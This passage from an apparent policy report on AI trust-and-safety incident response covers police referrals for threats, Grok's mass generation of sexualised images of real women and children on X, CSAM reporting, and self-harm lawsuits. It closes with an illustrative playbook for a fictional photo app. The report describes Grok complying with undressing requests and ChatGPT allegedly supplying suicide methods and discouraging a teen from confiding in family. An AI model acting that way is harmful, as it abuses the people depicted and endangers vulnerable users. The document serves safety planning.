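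Counting back 54 days from his release puts the arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter it was reporting on. The story may show that a referral can reach the right police force through two intermediaries, but it isn't evidence of how accurate the 200 were.

### Two referrals by Anthropic

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) uses news reports of police documents to describe two cases from the second half of 2026.

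On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police report. The man told the site's reporter that he had been joking. By 4 September, police had not arrested or charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Standard that the process had worked as intended.

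About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude early one Saturday morning that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to Gizmodo's and The Next Web's accounts of her arrest report, Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, reviewers read them because of their severity, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff says she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

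According to these reports, both users named a target and a weapon, but neither gave a date. A rule requiring all three would have excluded them. Few people would want a company to withhold either message from the police, but a reviewer couldn't rule out an innocent explanation for either one from the text.

The gap between Friday afternoon and Tuesday morning is harder to defend. It isn't public when Anthropic's reviewers first saw the message, so the delay may have come from the monitor, the queue or the decision. Whatever the cause, more than three days is a long time when someone says he has bought a rifle and names a victim. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's published policies describe what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold.

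### Where to set the threshold

Those who favour a lower threshold for contacting police can argue that police may have information a company lacks. A company has little beyond what a person wrote, while police may have an earlier complaint, a gun licence or a record of domestic violence. A chat that looks ambiguous to a company's reviewer might give an officer who knows the family the evidence they were missing. On this view, a company shouldn't wait until its own evidence is convincing, because it will rarely have the information police hold. Police can also start gently, with a phone call or a conversation at the person's door.

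The first argument for a high threshold is that many people write about violence, as fiction, in anger or because of frightening thoughts they would never act on, but very few of them attack anyone. The lower the threshold, the larger the share of harmless people among those referred. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. Officers who expect a gunman may also arrive with weapons drawn, and a suspect may spend weeks in custody before anyone hears their side. Too many weak reports would make urgent ones harder for police to find, and people who fear a police visit may stop describing violent thoughts to anyone.

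A little arithmetic shows where the two sides part. Let *p* be the chance that the user will attack someone if nobody intervenes, *s* the chance that a referral would stop the attack, *H* the harm of an attack and *M* the harm of a mistaken referral. A referral does more good than harm on average when

p × s × H > (1 − p) × M

which is the same as

p > M / (M + s × H)

Suppose an attack is as bad as 1,000 unnecessary police visits. The figures are invented, but they show how much the answer moves.

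| Assumption | Refer if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|
| A referral stops one attack in ten; a mistake means one unnecessary visit | 1% |
| A referral stops only one attack in a hundred | 9% |
| A referral stops one in ten, but a mistake means weeks in custody, as bad as 20 visits | 17% |

A company with a 1% threshold for contacting police would be right to report someone who almost certainly wouldn't hurt anybody, while a company with a 17% threshold would not report many frightening conversations. Two people who agree about how dangerous a user is could still disagree about whether to contact police, if one expects a careful visit from a local officer and the other expects a raid.

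The formula can't be used to score cases, since nobody can estimate a stranger's chance of attacking to within a few percentage points. It also leaves out the effect on everyone else who uses the product, which would raise the threshold. But it suggests that the same chat could justify a referral in a country with trained threat-assessment officers and not in one where the police detain people before asking questions.

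The Tumbler Ridge case supports dropping the requirement for a stated date, but not reporting every violent chat. Trained reviewers read the conversations in context, and some of them wanted to call the police. Such disagreement is rare and informative enough to justify escalation by itself. If any reviewer recommends a referral, someone with more expertise should look at the case the same day.

### Outside experts and a legal duty

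That expert could come from outside the company. Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations and decide whether police need to know, according to Giansante in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. Threat assessment specialists have seen many people who talk about violence and some who went on to commit it. Few content reviewers have that experience. An outsider also has less reason to worry about the company's reputation. Someone who knows the country can judge whether a message such as "I'll bring the rifle on Saturday" is a threat or a plan to go hunting.

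Sending cases to experts means that more people read private conversations, and it takes time that an urgent case may not allow. The experts are also less independent than they look if the company selects and pays them and can ignore their advice. A sensible approach would be to let staff refer plainly urgent cases to the police at once and send doubtful ones to the experts, with a time limit.

Giansante, writing for a Canadian internet law clinic, argues for a legal duty to report. Banks must report transactions they suspect of financing terrorism, and health professionals must report some patients who pose a serious threat. AI companies choose their own reporting thresholds and face no penalty when they choose badly, so they have an incentive not to report. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has also called for a national threshold at which AI companies must alert the police. A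 common rule would at least stop two companies from treating the same threat differently.

The comparison with banks is imperfect because banks send their reports to a specialist agency that reviews them before the police act, whereas a report about a chatbot user may go straight to patrol officers. A law that penalized companies for missed reports but not for mistaken ones would also encourage them to report anything doubtful. A better statute would define the threshold for reporting, name a body with the skill to assess reports, protect companies that act carefully whether or not they report, and require companies to publish their error rates.

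When Giansante wrote in May 2026, no clear legal framework in Canada required AI companies to alert the authorities. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only catastrophes. Representatives Foushee and Thompson cited Tumbler Ridge in a nonbinding letter urging AI companies to take immediate action. A court may impose requirements before a legislature does, since British Columbia's lawsuit asks for an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Because the law is unsettled, a company should have a lawyer check the rules in its main markets at least twice a year.

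### What a referral procedure has to specify

The cases so far suggest six things that staff need in writing before the first threat arrives.

| Part | What to write down | The case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Signs that justify a referral, with examples on both sides of the line; no requirement for a date | OpenAI found no imminent risk eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack |
| Decision-maker | One role, on duty at all hours, with a deputy; anyone who overrules it must do so in writing | Accounts differ on who decided in June 2025 |
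| Deadline | Hours from flag to decision, weekends included | Anthropic called the police on Tuesday about a threat from Friday |
| Evidence | Both sides of the relevant chats, with dates, context and any sign that the user was joking or writing fiction | The Brazilian lawyer says police received only the user's messages |
| Contact by country | A tested police contact in each main market and a fallback for the rest | OpenAI asked for a connection to the RCMP two days after the attack |
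| Record | What staff knew, what they considered, who disagreed and why they decided as they did | British Columbia and OpenAI are now fighting over documents |

Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025* attributes the detail about the RCMP to British Columbian officials. The officials also say that OpenAI had met them the day before and did not mention that it had banned the shooter's account.

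The criteria also have to cover people who threaten both themselves and others in the same conversation. OpenAI has cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Reviewers need to know that this policy does not apply when the person also threatens someone else.

A one-hour deadline seems reasonable when a user names a victim and claims to have a weapon, and a one-day deadline for cases that need an expert. No published evidence supports these exact figures. A company can find out what deadlines it can meet by running a drill on a Sunday night.

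It helps to send police the right evidence the first time. Under OpenAI's law enforcement policy, police who want user data must normally send a valid legal order that identifies the account and the period, and OpenAI supplies only what the order specifies (OpenAI, 2025). If the first package omits the chatbot's replies, investigators may not realise they are missing, and obtaining them could take weeks. Sending the user's entire history would also be a mistake, because most of it will have nothing to do with the threat.

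Staff should handle a case they decide not to refer to police as carefully as one they do refer. Ordinary logs may expire after 30 days, so staff should preserve the conversations, set a date to review the case and keep checking for new accounts from the same user. The record should let someone who wasn't involved understand the decision without knowing what happened afterward.

When a company builds a product on another company's model, their contract should also say which of them calls the police about a threat and how quickly the other must supply missing information. Otherwise, each may assume the other has called. For example, if a user of the writing assistant drafts a threatening letter to a former colleague, the model provider's monitor may flag it, but only the small firm that runs the assistant has the user's name and perhaps an address.

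Finally, the company should ask the police what came of each referral. They may not answer, especially during an investigation, but even partial replies would show whether the people referred tend to have weapons and plans or were venting. When a referral turns out to be wrong, the company should tell the police in writing, restore the account and correct its own records so that the next reviewer doesn't treat the mistake as a previous offence.

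## Cases of sexual imagery and self-harm

In the threat cases, staff had time to read and debate the messages. But a sexual image of a real person can cause harm as soon as someone posts it, and a conversation about suicide can endanger the user while it is still going on. Both harms had drawn public warnings before they reached a large scale, so the cases below show what happens when a company isn't ready for a misuse it could have foreseen.

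### Grok's photo editing on X

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and in January 2026 also owned the social network X. Grok has a public account on X. Users could ask it to alter a photo of someone else, and it would post the result for anyone to see. The person in the photo didn't have to agree, or even know.

Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that in late December 2025, people began using a new Grok editing feature to undress women and children in photos. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared an AI-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

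This was predictable from public information. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in photos on X if users asked. TechSpot notes that xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content that August. Google DeepMind's 2024 taxonomy of misuse already had separate entries for intimate images of adults and of children.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce such risks from its services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". According to internal documents described in press reports that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

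### How researchers estimated the volume

Three groups counted the images in different ways. AI Forensics, a European research organisation, reported its count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The New York Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to identify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk sued unsuccessfully in 2023, estimated the total from a random sample.

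| Who counted | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |

CCDH's calculation is simple:

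estimated total = (matching images in the sample / images in the sample) × all images posted

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the total as 4.6 million images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 such images overall (101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million). Even if every image was classified correctly, the sample contains so few cases that the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

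None of these totals is a count of victims. CCDH's definition includes images of people in swimwear, a few of the adults may have requested the edits themselves, and if ten strangers altered one woman's photo, she would be counted ten times. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but some may not have been illegal, because legal definitions are narrower than CCDH's.

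The differences between the estimates hardly matter to a response team, because at any of these rates an employee who looked at 100 of Grok's pictures would have seen dozens of sexualised ones.

### What X restricted, and when

| Date in 2026 | Restriction or statement | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| By 3 January | A post from Grok's account admits "lapses in safeguards" and promises urgent fixes | Make the same edits |
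| 8 or 9 January | Only paying users can create images through Grok's account on X | Pay, or use Grok's separate app and website |
| 14 January | X announces a block for all users on editing real people into revealing clothing | Use the app and website |

The first entry deserves little weight because a chatbot wrote the post. A company in this position needs a named person to say what it is fixing and by when.

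Conger and colleagues date the paid-only limit to 8 January, while Fortune (2026) reported it on the 9th. The limit significantly reduced the number of images but left the feature open to anyone willing to pay, although payment details can help investigators identify an offender. The Washington Times (2026) quotes X as saying explicitly that the later block applied to paid subscribers too.

AI Forensics found in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. This was before or just as X made its announcement, so the earlier limit or unannounced changes by X probably caused much of the decline. Interest may also have been fading.

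The restrictions were incomplete. X said it was blocking such edits in places where they are illegal, including the UK, but The Verge could still make them there with free accounts, according to TechSpot's report on the block. AI Forensics found that Grok's app and website produced far more explicit images than its account on X did. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. To contain this kind of misuse, responders therefore have to list every route to the same model and test each one after disabling the feature.

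X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it. Staff who take down a post need to check that the image file is also gone.

### The step that would have limited the harm soonest

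xAI could have prevented most of the misuse by testing Grok's image editing before launch. A tester could have uploaded a photo of a consenting adult colleague and typed the kind of request that 404 Media had reported seven months earlier. If Grok had complied, xAI could have launched the feature with edits to real people's bodies blocked. Testers must never try this with photos of children, because the test itself could produce illegal material.

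Once the feature was live, the fastest remedy was to turn off photo editing for everyone until it was fixed. The Times's estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If X had switched editing off on 3 January, when Grok's account posted an admission of the lapses, instead of restricting it on the 8th, there might have been about a million fewer such images. This figure is rough because the daily numbers varied.

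X also had an obvious signal when output from Grok's account rose fourteenfold in just over a week. A sudden rise can be harmless, but a playbook could require someone to look at a random sample of the output whenever volume triples in a day. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, noticed the traffic and on 6 January announced the highest engagement in X's history, without mentioning the images. Someone whose targets don't depend on usage should have the authority to switch off a feature.

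Turning off editing would also have interrupted harmless requests, such as removing a passer-by from a holiday photo, but for a few days that would have been a minor inconvenience. Some offenders would have moved to other "nudify" tools, but those lacked an audience. One of the largest forums for fake sexual images had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, far fewer items than Grok posted in a day.

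X relied partly on punishing users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That policy is reasonable, but a suspension comes only after the image is public, and Grok was receiving hundreds of thousands of requests a day.

### Investigations and the EU's new ban

Regulators reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI, according to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). Almost a year later, the two main European cases are still undecided.

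Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation of X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that in October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued provisional findings. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images because the Online Safety Act does not cover that.

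The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents on 8 January and opened a formal investigation on 26 January. According to its announcement, the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and submitted a report on them before deployment. As of 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as undecided.

The EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Commission. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* applies it to any system whose purpose is to make such images. The ban also covers a general image tool that lacks adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification.

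Those safeguards must reliably prevent the images, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and "correct observed or reported misuse". An image product therefore now needs a plan for acting on complaints to be sold lawfully in the EU.

The ban covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, so it might not cover many of the bikini pictures from the Grok case in January. A company's own rule should be broader, and could forbid any edit that sexualises or undresses a real person without their consent. Enforcement has only begun, and nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

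### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. It also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal request process, so the women whose photos Grok altered in January 2026 could not yet use that process.

The requester must identify the image, say where it is, state in good faith that the person shown did not consent, and provide a signature and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The duty applies to services that mainly host user posts, so it may not cover a private image generator. Like the EU ban, it does not cover every degrading picture.

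Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that Britain now also has a 48-hour deadline, while the EU has set no fixed one. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. The others mostly appeared on pages that advertised "nudify" tools beside their portraits, or in search results left over from removed material.

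Shultz and colleagues object that such rules take effect only after the harm and depend on victims finding the images themselves. The Grok case supports this objection. At its average rate in January, Grok would have posted another 400,000 sexualised images of women in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one. Removal duties are still worth having, since an image that stays up can reach an employer or a classmate years later, but they can't replace stopping the tool from generating such images.

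### Reporting child sexual abuse material

Staff need a separate procedure for sexual images of children, and they need to know it before they open the first complaint. Under US law, an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible and preserve what it reported for a year. The law does not require the service to search for such material.

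OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a checklist for firms that build on its models, recommends going further. Adapted to an image product, its main steps are:

1. Register with NCMEC or the local hotline before there is anything to report.
2. Link every upload to a user, and send the provider a safety identifier with each request.
3. Compare uploads with lists of known abuse images, using perceptual hashes, which still match after someone crops or resizes a file.
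4. Use a separate classifier for new images.
5. Write down who reviews reports, who can ban a user, and how to escalate an urgent case at night.
6. Report with enough detail, such as IP addresses and device IDs, for police to find the suspect and perhaps the child.
7. If a child is in immediate danger, call the emergency services first.

OpenAI offers developers a general moderation tool with a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category works only on text. A small firm that relied on it to check pictures would miss this material. OpenAI warns that the tool does not replace dedicated detection.

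Staff should not save the images to their own computers, paste them into a chat or forward them to a colleague for a second opinion, since possessing or sending such material can be a crime. The playbook should name the one system where trained reviewers may view the images, and a lawyer should approve that arrangement.

Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It found them with hash matching and classifiers that check what users upload. The number therefore counts uploads that Anthropic caught and doesn't measure how often people tried to generate such material. The OpenAI warnings described earlier are aimed at people who ask ChatGPT to generate it.

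### When the user is the person at risk

Someone who uses AI to create a nude image from a stranger's photo harms that person, and banning them protects others. A user who tells a chatbot that they want to die is in danger themselves. Banning them takes away a conversation they chose to have, may feel like punishment for speaking, and ends the company's chance to direct them to help. They may turn to a product with weaker safeguards, or tell no one.

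No company could ethically test how bans affect distressed users by banning some of them at random, so the argument against such bans rests on judgement. More conversation isn't always better for these users, since a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking until four in the morning may be displacing the friends or doctors who could help. Companies should ban anyone who uses a chatbot to push another person towards self-harm, as they would any other abuser.

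OpenAI says that ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, encourages people to contact professionals or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. If its systems and human reviewers detect possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parents, sharing only what they need to keep the teenager safe. In April 2026 it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive similar notices. The idea is promising because adults would choose the contact themselves while they are well.

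### OpenAI's estimates and tests

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Reviewing each case for ten minutes would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff. The model itself therefore has to respond first, with human review reserved for a small share of cases.

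OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method could change the figures a lot. The estimates also can't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed anyone. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and some of the users in these conversations may have come to ChatGPT because they were already in crisis.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians to define good answers. Its automated grader judged 91% of the updated GPT-5's answers acceptable on over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated answers themselves agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about the right reply.

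OpenAI also broadened its tests. It had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it now built a test set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It added emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard tests for new models. These changes address real weaknesses, but OpenAI measures whether answers follow its own guidance, and a user's condition a week later would be better evidence. GPT-5 is also several generations old, so the scores are useful mainly as an example of what to test.

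### Lawsuits over self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him information about methods and offered to help write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nothing in the product stopped the conversations.

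OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using ChatGPT, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by using the product without a parent's consent and bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI blamed his death partly on his "misuse" of the product.

The complaint and the reply are each one side's account, not findings, but a company can still learn from what both describe. Any maker could expect a distressed teenager to get past a warning by saying that a question is for a story. Once someone has disclosed a real plan, the model should not discuss methods, in that chat or the next, even if the person says the request is for fiction. If the allegation about the flags is right, the monitor worked but no one acted on its alerts.

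Two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025, alleging that it had released its GPT-4o model prematurely, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI releases child safety blueprint to fight AI enabled abuse* (2026).

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The October suits are less than two months old, too recent for a judgment on the facts.

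A single case can prove that a failure is possible. If the records show that a model gave a teenager dangerous information after repeated warnings, the company has a specific problem to fix, however well the model scores on average. The case can't show how often the failure happens or whether the teenager would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently. The evidence about cause is stronger in the Grok case, because Grok itself made the images and their number fell after X restricted it.

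### California's SB 243 and published protocols

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Bots used only for customer service are exempt. A general assistant that people treat as a friend could be covered, while the writing assistant probably isn't.

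As signed in October 2025, the law requires an operator to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish its details;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
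- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or urging them towards sexual conduct;
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals it made and what its protocols are.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law makes it easy to check whether a company has a protocol, but the number of referrals is a poor measure of the protocol's quality. A chatbot could reach a high count by showing a hotline number every time someone mentions a sad film. It would be more useful to know how many people opened the referral link and how many serious conversations got no referral.

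Anthropic publishes a protocol for expressions of suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) explains how the company's safeguards work. Anthropic trains Claude to respond with compassion and point people to human support. A small classifier also scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of risk, including fiction centred on suicide. If it finds any, the app displays a banner with ways to reach a helpline. ThroughLine, a crisis-support company, maintains the helpline network, which covers more than 170 countries.

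The banner is useful because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The user still sees a number to call even if a long role play has caused the model to respond badly.

Anthropic's test results also show why a protocol has to cover whole conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in 86% of longer conversations. When it took over real conversations that older models had already handled badly, it responded appropriately in 70% of them. Opus 4.5 is now outdated, and it scored better than Claude Opus 4.1 on all three tests. Still, a company that tests only single messages would probably overestimate how well its product handles longer conversations.

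### First actions and help for those harmed

| | Sexual images of a real person | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An image can spread within minutes, and copies may last for years | Risk may build over months, then become urgent in minutes |
| Who can report it | The person shown or anyone who sees the post; often nobody if the image stays private | Usually only the user, sometimes a parent or friend |
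| First action | Turn off the feature and remove the image | Keep talking, withhold information about methods, and offer local crisis help |
| Account | Suspend it and keep the evidence | Normally leave it open, with tighter safeguards |

The same alert system can cover both sexual imagery and self-harm, as long as the penalties differ. Suspending any account after three serious flags would be sensible for an image tool but dangerous for a companion chatbot. When a user threatens someone else as well as themselves, the police referral procedure also applies.

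People shown in sexual images first need the images removed, and from more than one site. The reporting form shouldn't make them upload the image again. Staff should confirm when they have deleted the file, give the person a reference number for the police, and block further edits of the same photo.

They can also direct adults to StopNCII, a free service that makes a hash of the image on the person's own device. Participating platforms can use the hash to block copies without anyone there having to see the original. For people who were under 18 in the picture, NCMEC runs a similar service called Take It Down, which is separate from the American law of the same name. In the UK, children can use Report Remove, from the Internet Watch Foundation and the children's charity NSPCC.

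A user in crisis needs a person to talk to, in a language they speak, on a line that is open at that hour. The company should regularly check the helplines it lists for each country, because someone who reaches a dead number may not seek help again. If a user dies, the family may ask for the conversations. The playbook should name one employee to speak to the family, and that employee should stop the automatic deletion of the user's logs on the day the family calls.

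## A worked playbook for one misuse scenario

Pellow is an invented company with 180 employees and annual revenue of €30 million. Its photo-editing app runs on an image model rented from a provider. A user uploads a photo, types an instruction such as "remove the man behind us", and downloads the result or shares it through a public link. Customers use the app on their phones, on the website or through a plug-in for businesses. Each day they edit about 60,000 photos of people.

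The playbook below covers users who make sexual images of real people. All of Pellow's numbers are illustrative, including its limits, deadlines, targets and test results, and a real company would need its own. Each entry is marked to show whether measurement, cases or professional judgement alone supports it, and an entry with mixed support has two marks.

### 1. Scenario and people at risk

*Support: cases.*

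A user uploads a photo of someone they know, gets the app to undress or sexualise that person, and posts the picture or threatens to. As in the Grok case, most of the people at risk are women and girls, and many will never have used the app.

Pellow forbids these edits even when the user claims to have permission. The EU's new ban requires "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" from the person shown, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A user can't establish that by ticking a box. One drawback of Pellow's rule is that an adult can't make such a picture of herself. A swimwear shop can still correct the colours in its catalogue, because that edit doesn't undress or sexualise anyone.

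### 2. Preventive settings at launch

*Support: measurement for the checks, judgement for the limits.*

Pellow sells the app under its own name, so it has a provider's duties under the EU AI Act and needs adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Jarovsky explains that the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. For Pellow that is €2.1 million. If it grew into the next size class, the higher figure would apply, raising the maximum to €35 million.

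Pellow launches with these settings:

- One check reads the instruction, and another compares the finished picture with the upload. A beach photo shows bare skin before anyone edits it, so the second check looks for what the edit changed.
- The user sees the picture only after it passes both checks.
- A new account can edit 20 photos of people a day and can't create public links for the first 24 hours.
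- Pellow keeps a perceptual hash of each upload for 30 days.
- Engineers can switch off each type of edit separately, on every route into the app.

The controlled tests of monitors described earlier used text, so Pellow has to test its own picture checks. Before launch, testers make 300 attempts on each route, using photos of adults who have consented. If all *n* attempts fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), or 1% for 300 attempts. If users made 500 similar attempts a day, up to five could still succeed. Users may also find methods that the testers never tried.

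### 3. Signals and thresholds

*Support: cases for the signals, judgement for the thresholds.*

| Signal (thresholds illustrative) | Response |
|---|---|
| One report from anyone, with or without an account | A reviewer reads it within 30 minutes, at any hour |
| Five blocked sexual edits by one account in a day | Software pauses editing on the account until a reviewer has looked |
| Twice as many blocked edits as in the same hour last week | The on-call lead reads the blocked instructions |
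| Three times the usual number of edits of people in a day | A reviewer looks at 100 public pictures |
| One sexualised picture in a daily random sample of 200 public pictures | The reviewer opens an incident |
| A warning from the provider, another platform, a journalist or the police | The on-call lead takes it directly |

The random sample is good at detecting widespread misuse. If one public picture in 100 is sexualised, a daily sample of 200 will include at least one sexualised picture on 87% of days. If the rate is one in 1,000, that falls to 18%. Pellow will mostly learn of rarer misuse through reports, so a single report is enough to start a review.

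The person shown doesn't have to send Pellow the sexual image. If she recognises the original photo, she can upload that instead, and software compares its hash with the stored hashes of users' uploads. This can identify the account even if the edited picture has only appeared elsewhere. It fails if she doesn't know which photo the user chose, or if the user uploaded it more than 30 days ago. Staff never tell her which account matched, because a stalker could otherwise use the form to investigate someone.

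### 4. Severity levels

*Support: judgement alone.*

| Level | Any one of these is enough (numbers illustrative) | Response begins within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A check stopped the edit and nobody received a sexual image | One working day |
| 2 | A user made a sexual image of one adult, with no sign that anyone else has it | 4 hours |
| 3 | Someone shared the image or threatened the person shown; the images show several people; or the same method works again | 1 hour |
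| 4 | Someone shown may be under 18; users made more than 100 images in a day; or new ones still appear an hour after containment began | 15 minutes |

If staff can't decide between two levels, they use the higher one for the first hour. Press attention isn't a criterion.

The level determines how fast staff act and whom they wake. How much of the app they switch off depends on how the user made the picture. Even a single image of a child is always level 4, including when pausing one account is enough to prevent more images.

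### 5. Decision-maker and deputy

*Support: cases.*

The on-call trust and safety lead decides. If the lead doesn't answer within ten minutes, the on-call engineering manager takes over with the same powers. Either can switch off any part of the app for 24 hours without asking anyone. The chief executive can reverse the decision only in writing, after reading a summary of what users made.

Neither person's bonus depends on how much people use the app. The head of product has a say in restoring a feature but not in switching it off. Pellow separates these roles because of the Grok case, and names one decision-maker because of the confusion over Tumbler Ridge.

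### 6. Containment, from the narrowest step to the widest

*Support: cases for checking every route, judgement for the order.*

| Step | Action | Others affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disable the public link and remove the image file behind it | Almost nobody |
| 2 | Pause the account and any others that share its device or payment card | Relatives who share a tablet |
| 3 | Block further edits of the same photo | Anyone with an innocent use for it |
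| 4 | Block the wording and close variants | A few users with harmless requests |
| 5 | Block changes to bodies and clothes | Fashion shops, costume designers |
| 6 | Block all edits of photos that show people | Most users |
| 7 | Turn off photo editing | Everyone |

The lead can take the first four steps together. If a reworded request still works, or the case is level 4 and nobody understands the method, the lead goes straight to step 6. After each step, an engineer tests the phone app, the website and the plug-in.

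The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises stopping ongoing harm first and making containment reversible. Every step here is easy to undo except removing the file, and Pellow keeps a restricted copy of it.

### 7. Evidence to preserve

*Support: judgement alone.*

The pause button first saves the account's records, which include the upload, the instruction, the picture, the check's scores, the versions of the model and its settings, the account and device details, and the number of people who opened the link. CoSAI recommends keeping the output itself because a model may not produce the same one again. Staff also write down each action they take and when.

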